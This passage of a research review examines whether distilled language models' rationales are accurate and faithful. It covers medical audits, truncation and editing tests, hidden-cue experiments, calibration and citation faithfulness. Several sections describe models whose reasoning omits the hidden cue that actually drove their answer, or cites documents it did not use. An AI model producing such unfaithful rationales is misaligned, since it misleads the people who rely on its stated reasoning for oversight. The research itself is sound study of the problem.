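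The student also writes less after training, according to the published counts. An average rationale had 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 false ones before training, and 3.2 of each afterwards. So the error rate rose partly because the student added false steps, but more because it dropped correct ones. Some of the dropped steps were headings and other filler, but the error rate still rose 17 points with filler excluded.

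A correctness filter would miss most of these false steps. If a developer trained another model on the student's rationales that passed the filter, 40.5% of the classified steps in the training set would be false, according to the same judge.

### How much depends on the judge

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with different judges and different ways of preparing the text. The first row below covers the full test set, the last covers 150 steps, and the others cover 500 questions.

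| Judge and method | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6, without the correct answer | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6, after rewriting each model's steps in the other's style | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6, text split into chunks of sentences | 60.1 | 77.5 |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 |
| Clinical expert | 27.4 | 40.7 |

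The error rate rises in every row, but estimates for the untrained model range from 9.7% to 60.1%. Judges differ in how strict they are and in how readily they answer "uncertain". Step length also affects the error rate, because one false claim makes the whole step an error and longer steps can contain more claims. The audit therefore doesn't establish that half of what a distilled medical model writes is false. The comparison between the two versions of the student is much more reliable, because the judge, questions and method are the same for both.

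The results from the two smaller judges are weaker support than the table suggests, because these judges marked between 52% and 76% of steps as uncertain. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the increase shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B and 0.25 for Hunyuan-A13B. Kimi-K2.6 marked far fewer steps as uncertain, and its increase stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or as errors.

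Withholding the correct answer from the judge is an important check, because a judge that has it may look for faults in any reasoning that reaches a different answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by giving seven judge models 50 sound solutions to physics problems, each with a wrong answer described as correct. The judges' rate of reporting errors rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly reported cases they located the error in a step of the reasoning, not in the conclusion.

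The same bias probably distorted one of Jiang and colleagues' more striking results. Steps that propose or compare diagnoses seemed to worsen most after training, as their error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. When the judge did not have the answer, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The error rate across all steps still rose under this check, but the claim that diagnostic steps worsened most is doubtful.

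The expert, who did not know which model had written each step, found errors in only 2.4% of the teacher's steps, so Kimi-K2.6's rate of 17.3% may be too high. (All the expert's rates are estimates weighted to represent the full set of steps.) With 150 steps spread over three sources, the 13-point difference between the two versions of the student would not be convincing alone. If each source had 50 steps, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The 38-point difference between student and teacher is much too large to be due to chance. More experts and a larger sample would be the most useful addition to this study.

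### Why a correct answer says little about its rationale

Jiang and colleagues begin their explanation by pointing out that a correct answer verifies little of the rationale. Choosing among four options conveys at most two bits of information, while the rationale makes a series of claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternatives, so many false rationales are compatible with the right letter. For example, the MedReason student described earlier chose the right diabetes drug but put it in the wrong class.

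Fine-tuning trains the student on the whole rationale but rewards only resemblance to the teacher's text, so the student can learn to write like an expert without having the expert's knowledge. When the teacher rules out a disease, it cites a particular test result because it has learned that the result matters. The student learns that a test result belongs at that point in the text, and if it hasn't learned which one, it fills in a plausible one.

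*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reached a similar conclusion three years earlier, finding that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its fluent, confident and well-structured style but remained weak on factual accuracy.

Another possible cause is that training on unfamiliar facts can damage a model's existing knowledge, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. A medical expert's rationales presumably contain many facts that are new to an 8-billion-parameter student, so the student may be losing some of what it knew as well as filling gaps with guesses.

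The audit cannot separate these causes. When a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, replaced DeepSeek in one comparison, the student's majority-vote accuracy rose only to 78.8%, and its step error rate rose to 41.1%, compared with 50.3% under DeepSeek. Qwen3-14B probably writes fewer facts that the student does not know, but it also comes from the same model family as the student and writes more like the student does. Either difference could have reduced the harm. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the full cause.

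Training barely changed how much the student hedged, so the wording of its rationales gives readers little warning that they have become less reliable overall. Within a rationale, a hedged step was still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, so hedging can help a reader decide which steps to check first.

Rewarding only the final answer causes a related problem in reinforcement learning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models this way on questions about stories and general knowledge. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. Atmakuru and Goyal used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models would later choose some of these false facts. On average, models chose a false fact 4.83 percentage points more often after it had appeared in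 a rewarded response, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training set.

It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false statement within the same response. This is a reason to be cautious about prompts that tell a teacher to stage uncertainty and self-correction, like the one in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. A student trained on a staged mistake might learn the mistake as well as the correction. Atmakuru and Goyal did not study distillation, so this is a conjecture.

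### Does the student choose its answer first?

The student could also produce false steps because it picks an option immediately and then invents support for it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had each version of the student write a full rationale and recorded the option it finally chose. They cut the rationale off before the first step and after each step, added the words "The answer is (" and read the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D. A student that only justifies an early choice should strongly favour its eventual answer before it writes anything, and keep favouring it as it writes.

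| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average step after which the choice no longer changes | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Steps that correct or reconsider something (%) | 6.8 | 8.2 |

All four measures moved in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts, so the extra false steps do not seem to come from a stronger tendency to choose the answer before writing the rationale.

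Before it writes any of its rationale, the trained student already gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for an even guess. It typically settles on that answer within the first two steps of a rationale that averages seven. The test therefore does not show that the student reasons its way to its answers from the beginning. These figures don't show whether the remaining steps influence the answer.

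The result might also differ with an answer-conditioned teacher. In mathematics, students of such teachers stated their answers early more often than students of answer-blind teachers. Jiang and colleagues did not train a student on an answer-conditioned teacher's rationales, so their audit did not test whether showing the teacher the answer would make the student's medical statements more or less accurate.

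### Where the effect appears and where it does not

Jiang and colleagues tested other student models and other subjects. In the table, "MedQA sample" means the first 500 test questions, and accuracy is for a single answer.

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after (%) | Step error rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA sample | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA sample | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
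| Qwen3-32B, MedQA sample | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA sample | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA sample | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

Larger students' rationales also become less accurate, but by a smaller amount. MedMCQA is the worst case because the student, which had trained on MedQA, wrote less accurate rationales for these new questions and didn't answer them any better.

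Mistral 7B is the only student whose steps clearly improved by this measure. It started with so little medical knowledge that it could learn some medicine from the teacher's texts along with the style. But the improvement is uncertain because the judge could not classify 14.9% of its steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If those steps count as errors, the error rate after training is about 57%, no better than before.

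On ARC-Challenge the error rate hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short rationales that are closely tied to the answer, and to a student that already scored over 90%. But ARC-Challenge is also multiple choice, so its answers contain about as little information as MedQA's. The main difference is probably that Qwen3-8B already knows school science. If so, gaps in the student's knowledge matter at least as much as the brevity of the answer.

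The GSM8K results also fit Jiang and colleagues' account poorly. Flawed working is much less likely to lead to the right number than to the right letter on a multiple-choice question, yet the error rate rose. They exclude mathematics from their claim because the teacher's steps contained more errors than the untrained student's (8.8% compared with 6.7%).

### Audits in other fields

An earlier medical study, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), found that fine-tuning made the statements in rationales more accurate. It extracted the medical claim from each step, retrieved relevant textbook passages and had GPT-4o decide whether the two agreed. After fine-tuning on about 40,000 medical questions with written reasoning, the share of claims that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. The student was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Like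 Mistral 7B, it started with about half of its claims wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The steps also became less useful for reaching the answer. The study measured how much each step helped a separate model predict the correct answer, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.22. So a student can learn to write truer statements that contribute less to its argument.

In document-based question answering, plain distillation produced a small version of the split that Jiang and colleagues found. *STEPER* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on rationales from Llama 3.1 70B for questions that require several searches. The student was tested on questions that each divide into two simpler ones, and GPT-4o judged whether its rationale contained enough information to answer both.

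| Model | Accuracy (%) | Simpler questions the rationale can answer (%) | Correct answers whose rationale covers both simpler questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B teacher | 56.8 | 70.4 | 86.0 |
| 8B model, untrained | 48.4 | 66.7 | 86.0 |
| 8B student, plain distillation | 50.3 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| 8B student, step-by-step distillation | 55.7 | 72.0 | 87.9 |

Plain distillation raised accuracy by two points but made the rationales less complete. It trains the student to write the whole rationale with all the documents in view. The step-by-step method trains the student to write each step from only the documents found so far, as it does in use, and improved both accuracy and completeness. This suggests that the loss of completeness is avoidable, at least when documents supply the facts. However, the test measures whether the needed information is present, not whether every statement is true.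 *STEPER* also filtered its training rationales only by their final answers, and acknowledges that this lets through bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) classify errors on questions about American civil procedure and call such cases "Right Conclusion from False Premise(s)". They studied existing models without training them further, so their work shows that the problem occurs in law but not whether distillation makes it more common.

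Yeadon and colleagues examined three leading models' solutions to very difficult physics problems, 237 in all, using physicists' annotations and a debate between language models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the error was in a side remark, in an exploratory or later repaired passage, or in a calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether the frequency of a violin's resonance goes up or down when a mute is added. It correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was about the resonance's loudness.

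Jiang and colleagues did not sort false steps by whether the answer relied on them, and many may not have affected it. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps connect in 1,260 texts by five models and found that reasoning models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. Such an error does not change the answer, but it can still mislead a doctor or student who reads the rationale to learn why the answer is right.

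## Does the student's answer depend on its rationale?

Some models rely heavily on the reasoning they write before an answer, while others would give nearly the same answers without it. Reading the rationales does not reveal which kind of model wrote them, a problem that *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) calls observational equivalence. Researchers therefore change the rationale or the documents and check whether the answer changes.

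### Cutting the rationale short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer each time.

Cutting the answer-blind lighthouse rationale after its second sentence leaves only the discussion of 1919. If the student answers 1919 at that point and 1924 at the end, the later sentences changed its answer. This does not prove that their reasoning changed it, because the student may have copied the date from the last sentence, "The answer is 1924." If the student answers 1924 at every cut, it did not need the text to reach that answer. The rationale could still accurately describe how it found the date, since a model can work something out internally and then report it correctly.

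A stricter measure, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replaces the whole rationale with three dots and counts the rationale as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues are more careful, writing that reasoning can be faithful even if it is produced after the conclusion, and unfaithful even if it is produced before.

Each dependence score below is the area above a curve that plots how many answers already match the final one when the rationale is cut off at each point. A score of 0 means that every answer already matched before the first sentence of the rationale.

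| Task | Dependence, text cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
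| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the school science tasks. The model seems to depend on its reasoning mainly where it cannot answer without it. However, accuracy gains are a poor guide to how much the model depends on its reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet it affected the model's answers more than in any other task except algebra. Wei and colleagues' accuracy gains with InstructRAG therefore cannot show that the student uses the rationales it writes.

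Lanham and colleagues also ruled out two other ways the text might help. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit did not depend on information encoded in the exact wording. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones did.

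### Corrupting a step or swapping the rationale

The "mistake added" scores come from a test in which another model rewrote one sentence to include an error and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

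Here the model clearly followed the altered step. When the answer stays the same despite a mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the rationale or corrected the error. A RAG student can easily correct errors because it has the documents in its context. If someone changed "1924" to "1931" in its lighthouse rationale, a careful student would check Document 1 again and still answer 1924.

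A model that can reach its answer without a rationale may still change that answer when given an incorrect rationale. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the rationale changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting an incorrect rationale changed answers more often. On a task about spotting anachronisms, it changed more than half of the answers for every model, even though reasoning improved accuracy least on that task.

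If a student changes its answer to match a swapped rationale, this shows that a rationale can influence its answer, but not that it needed its own rationale to reach the original answer. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) presents a method for making answers depend more on the rationale, but cautions that this sensitivity does not establish faithful reasoning and that stronger dependence does harm when the rationale is wrong.

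### Removing or editing the cited document

In RAG, researchers can also intervene on the documents. Suppose a student answers 1924 and cites Document 1, but the lighthouse is famous enough that the student may have memorised the date.

| Change to the input | New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Document 1 | 1919, or no date | The student needed Document 1 |
| Remove Document 1 | 1924 | The student knows the date, but may have used Document 1 as well |
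| Change 1924 to 1927 in Document 1 | 1927 | The student took the date from Document 1 |
| Change 1924 to 1927 in Document 1 | 1924 | The student's memory overruled Document 1 |
| Change 1924 to 1927 in Document 1 | Both dates, with a warning | The student read Document 1 and doubted it |

Editing is more informative than removal because the student has to choose between the document and its memory. Even the answer 1927 shows only where the student got the date. It might have copied the year nearest the word "lamp" without considering 1919, regardless of what it wrote in its rationale.

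In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the editing test on six models with questions from ASQA, one of InstructRAG's benchmarks. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the documents, replaced it throughout the documents with a false one, and asked again. The share of answers that kept the original number ranged from 1.2% for a model with half a billion parameters to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to InstructRAG's student.

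The answers from memory included citations about as often as the others. Llama gave 70 such answers and cited a document for 66 of them, although the edit had removed the original number from every document. A separate model that checks whether documents support a claim could not tell the answers from memory apart from the rest.

These rates depend on how believable the edit is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In some of the cases counted as answers from memory, the model may therefore have read the document and rejected it. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases the rejection was explicit, and the answer included the false number, the remembered one and an objection to the source. The test is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles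 unedited, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the true year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Methods that remove documents instead of editing them were poor at identifying answers that came from memory. One established method, ContextCite, did no better than chance. Removing one document changes little when others contain the same date, and a model that read the date in a document can still answer from memory once that document is gone.

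Fallback on memory is a major concern for InstructRAG, whose base model answers 69.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly without any documents. With documents, the untrained model reaches only 71.4% and the trained student 78.5%. The base model without documents and the trained student with them must therefore both be right on at least 69.4 + 78.5 − 100 = 47.9% of the questions. So for at least 61% of its correct answers on TriviaQA, the student could cite a document for something its base model would have said anyway. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, the share is at most 34%, because the base model answers only 22.8% of questions correctly without documents and the student answers 66.2% with them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models already hold most of the knowledge these benchmarks require, probably because test questions leaked into their training data.

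But a model that knows an answer may still take it from the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without documents for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, yet it followed the edited document in 191 of those cases. If InstructRAG's student behaves similarly, it may also take many familiar answers from the documents, but nobody seems to have run the editing test on it. When the document and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer, so it may have no single source.

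Even when an answer is correct, its citation can also be independent of the document's content. Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode that was also among the documents. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the documents. On questions from the same source, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims.

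Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need an unedited control. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence, and the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it did so 100% of the time, because they had selected passages that the model cited. Without this control, the 79% to 90% rate could be mistaken for severe unfaithfulness.

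### Gains that survive shuffled rationales

The tests so far change the text given to a trained model. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, changed the training text instead, to find out which features of a rationale make a student more accurate. They gave the teacher, Mistral 7B, the correct label (the letter of the right option) and had it explain that answer, so the rationales were answer-conditioned. The students were three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, which answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life and elementary science. The table gives averages over the three students.

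| Training text | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | QuaRel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

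Students did best when the rationale followed the label. A language model writes from left to right, so a rationale that follows the label cannot have produced it, and a trained student can answer without writing one. The order of the rationale's words hardly mattered when the rationale came last. Cutting the rationale from an average of 36 tokens to the 15 that most affected the label, as calculated on a trained model, lost none of the gain. Words that merely resemble the label did not help, so the gain depends on the rationale's content, even if not on its argument.

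For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the key tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster". A student that learns to predict these words after the answer probably strengthens its associations between the question and the right option, and so becomes more accurate without learning to work through an argument. This may also help explain why InstructRAG's student improved even when its teacher had no documents to reason about.

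When the rationale came first, shuffling it reduced students' accuracy on QuaRel to 32.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The students must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the low score does not show that they had lost a chain of logic. In a related test that blanked out most of the rationale, students often filled their output with blanks until they ran out of space.

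The two orders also probably differ less than their names suggest. The sample rationales in the teacher's prompt begin by naming an option, as in "The answer is A because", and the teacher probably copied this opening often. If so, many students in the "rationale, then label" condition also chose an option before giving any reasons. The experiment shows that accuracy can rise without reasoning, but it hardly tested students that reason first.

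Results from commonsense questions should not be extended to mathematics, where Lee and colleagues raised a student's score by almost 25 points by deleting one line from each training chain. Developers also cannot count on rationales to improve a student. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) found in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that training recent models on mathematical rationales mostly made them less accurate. Such training usually helped on 15 other tasks, which they had chosen because the teachers far outperformed the students.

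### Correct answers after incorrect traces

If an answer depends on the reasoning before it, teaching a student false reasoning should make its answers worse. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions that come with a passage. A program built each trace (their word for the reasoning text) from two steps, one stating the type of question and the other stating the fact needed to answer it. Both steps were right in one training set and wrong in the other, but the final answer was correct in both sets.

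The last column gives how often the students trained on incorrect traces nevertheless stated the right fact.

| Student and test | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) | Right fact stated after incorrect training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
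| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO (web searches) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI (short stories) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 0 |

Incorrect traces led to more accurate answers than correct traces in three of the seven comparisons, and to less accurate answers in the other four. The three comparisons that favored incorrect traces all involved small students, while the 8-billion-parameter student did slightly better with correct traces.

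On CoTemp QA and MARCO, training on incorrect traces only partly worked. Students still stated the right fact in 44% to 76% of cases, so their answers could have depended on it. The bAbI results are much clearer because the Qwen student never stated the right fact, yet it still answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. Its answers cannot have followed from its traces in the way a reader would assume. It is as if a student wrote "Document 2 gives the size of the herring fleet, so the answer is 1924", and 1924 was correct. The Llama student lost eight points, which suggests that its traces had some influence.

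Training on correct traces did not produce reliable traces either. On bAbI, 71.5% of responses had a right answer but a flawed trace, and only 22.6% had both right. Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers occur together in students trained on incorrect traces, and conclude that the two are independent. But failing to find a link does not establish independence, and for one of the two students the test came fairly close to finding one.

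One hundred people then rated four kinds of trace on a five-point scale for whether the text helped them understand the model's conclusion. The program's correct traces scored 4.86, and long reasoning texts from the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.31. Like other human ratings, these scores measure plausibility. The order was mostly reversed when the traces were used as training text, and R1's texts produced the most accurate students in all but one case.

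### Students that need their reasoning

Other distilled models depend far more on their reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared three students of DeepSeek-R1 with three ordinary chat models and two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. The R1 students changed their answer in 65% of cases, the chat models in 25% and the reinforcement-learning models in 24%. On most tasks, the chat models' confidence in their final answer also barely changed as they wrote their reasoning, which suggests that they were justifying an answer they had already chosen.

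Part of the 65% reflects how badly the R1 students answer when they cannot reason first. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they scored 19% to 20% without reasoning, no better than guessing, and 66% to 86% with it. The chat models scored 74% to 87% without reasoning, and reasoning did not improve their scores. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student probably did badly because it had learned always to write before answering, since a model that large is very unlikely to have lost so much common sense. On reading-passage questions from a law school entrance test, the same student scored 86% both with and without reasoning.

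The R1 students' confidence often jumped at the end of the text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole text was necessary, but the last step may state the answer, which the model then repeats.

Even so, these students depend on their text in a way that Wadhwa and colleagues' students did not. Training probably explains much of the difference. When the label always comes first in training, a student doesn't need the text after it to predict the label, whereas a student trained on long reasoning before every answer may never learn to answer without that reasoning. The medical student models that Jiang and colleagues examined also settled on their answers slightly later after distillation.

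An answer can depend on a rationale that is not faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading cue to the prompt, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or a hidden data field that marked it as the answer. When the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the cue's influence.

On CommonsenseQA, the smallest R1 student almost never mentioned the hidden field, yet its confidence in the marked option grew as it wrote. The text was moving it towards an answer while leaving out the main reason for that answer. QwQ-32B, one of the reinforcement-learning models, acknowledged the cues much more often, but in those cases its confidence was high from the start and barely changed, so what it wrote had little effect on the answer.

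In the lighthouse case, a hidden note might give the answer as 1919. One student never mentions the note in its rationale, argues for 1919 from the harbour lamps, and would have answered differently if its rationale had been cut off halfway. Another settles on 1919 immediately and then writes that it is following the note. A test that cuts rationales short would favour the first student, although only the second discloses that its answer came from the note.

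### Students of answer-conditioned teachers

DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, so findings about its students may not apply to students whose teachers started from the answer. There appears to be no 2026 study that truncates, corrupts or swaps the rationales of students trained on answer-conditioned text. The closest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, whose answer-conditioned student stated its final answer early more often than its answer-blind counterpart did. The answer-conditioned student did so in 74.2% of its wrong responses and 44.7% of its correct ones. One would expect this if the student often guesses and then defends the guess. But hard problems could cause both early guesses and wrong answers, and a student that states an answer early may still check it and be ready to change it.

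Their matched pair of students could be used for a direct test. Researchers could cut each response just before the answer first appears, ask the student to answer from there, and compare how often each student gives the same answer as in its full response. For document-based questions, they could edit the cited passage and compare InstructRAG's student with the version trained on answers alone. If the rationales had taught InstructRAG's student to use its documents, it should follow the edited passage more often than the other version.

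## Has training on rationales been shown to make models more trustworthy?

Training on rationales has been shown to make models more trustworthy only in some respects. It can bring a student's confidence closer to its real accuracy, mainly on tasks where it also makes the student more accurate. Its effect on how students respond to misleading cues is mixed, and InstructRAG's citation scores were lower after fine-tuning than with prompting alone. No experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more wrong answers when the model they use was trained on rationales.

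These results concern separate properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Property | What a trustworthy model does |
|---|---|
| Calibration | It is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80% |
| Robustness | It answers correctly even when a misleading pattern points to a wrong answer |
| Faithful citation | It cites the document that its statement came from |
| Usefulness to readers | Its explanations lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones |

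### Calibration

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, including school mathematics, commonsense questions and judging the sentiment of a text. For each task, they trained one student on answers alone and another on rationales followed by answers. The teacher, GPT-3.5, tried each question up to ten times without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept only the rationales that reached it.

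Each student answered every test question ten times, with some randomness. Its most common answer counted as its prediction, and the share of the ten answers that agreed counted as its confidence. Zhu and colleagues then sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

> ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. Suppose a student answers each of 100 questions ten times. On 60 questions all ten answers agree, so its confidence is 1.0, but only 48 of those predictions are right, so its accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. On the other 40, six of the ten answers agree and 24 predictions are right, so confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

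Training on rationales instead of bare answers improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks but lowered accuracy on 11. The next table averages results over the five tasks where calibration improved most, which are mainly mathematical.

| Model | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.122 |
| Untrained, writes a rationale first | 0.105 |
| Trained on bare answers | 0.506 |
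| Trained on rationales | 0.059 |

Training on rationales helps mostly by avoiding the damage that training on bare answers does. The student trained on rationales was better calibrated than the untrained model on only three of the 18 tasks.

The changes in calibration also closely follow the changes in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues fitted this line:

> improvement in ECE = 0.75 × (change in accuracy) + 0.046

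They attribute the link to task difficulty, since rationales helped most on hard tasks. Part of the link may be arithmetic. A student trained on bare answers probably gives nearly the same answer all ten times, so its confidence stays close to 100% and its calibration error is close to its share of wrong answers. Anything that makes such a student more accurate also lowers its calibration error. The formula also predicts that calibration improves by 4.6 points when accuracy does not change, which suggests a smaller benefit beyond this. It predicts worse calibration if accuracy falls by more than about 6 points.

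A developer can use this kind of confidence to decide which answers a person should check, but it is a poor guide to whether the rationales are correct. The medical student model that Jiang and colleagues audited became better calibrated while its share of false steps rose. Readers also normally see only one rationale, not all ten answers, and its tone may not reflect how often the other nine would have disagreed.

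### Misleading cues

Training data often contains patterns that let a model predict the right answer for the wrong reason. In the sentence-pair task that Camburu and colleagues used, pairs containing the word "nobody" are contradictions unusually often. A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, without comparing the sentences.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether explanations written by people reduce this habit. They trained six small models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on the sentence-pair task and on commonsense questions. The models learned to give the label before the explanation, so any benefit had to come from training.

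Ross and colleagues collected test items in which misleading words point to the wrong label. With 1,000 training examples of the sentence-pair task, training on explanations raised BART-base's accuracy on these items by 1.4 points, from 56.9%. With 10,000 examples it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, from 71.1%, and with 100,000 it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. GPT-2 medium gained 3.6 points with 1,000 examples and lost 1.4 with 50,000. Larger models within a family benefited more, but the results varied between models and tasks. The researchers conclude that making a model more explainable can make it less robust.

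One possible reason is that explanations add information that a small training set lacks, but when data is plentiful, writing them competes with the task. The models are much smaller and older than today's student models, so the study is mainly a warning against assuming that a model trained on good reasons will base its answers on good reasons.

Rationales can also introduce a misleading cue. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied ECQA, a set of human explanations for commonsense questions. Every explanation starts with the correct option and then rejects the others. The researchers trained a small T5 model on questions, only 5% of which included an explanation in the input. When given explanations at test time, the model answered 93.9% of questions correctly with the sentences in their original order, but only 76.7% with the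 sentences shuffled. It had apparently learned to favour the option the explanation discussed first.

Many answer-conditioned rationales open with the answer, which gives a student model the same cue. The student could learn to rely on that answer instead of the steps that follow.

### Citations

InstructRAG's citation scores measure whether a document supports a statement, but not whether the statement came from it. To test whether it did, Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or take the information from elsewhere. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it was, provided the answer stays the same.

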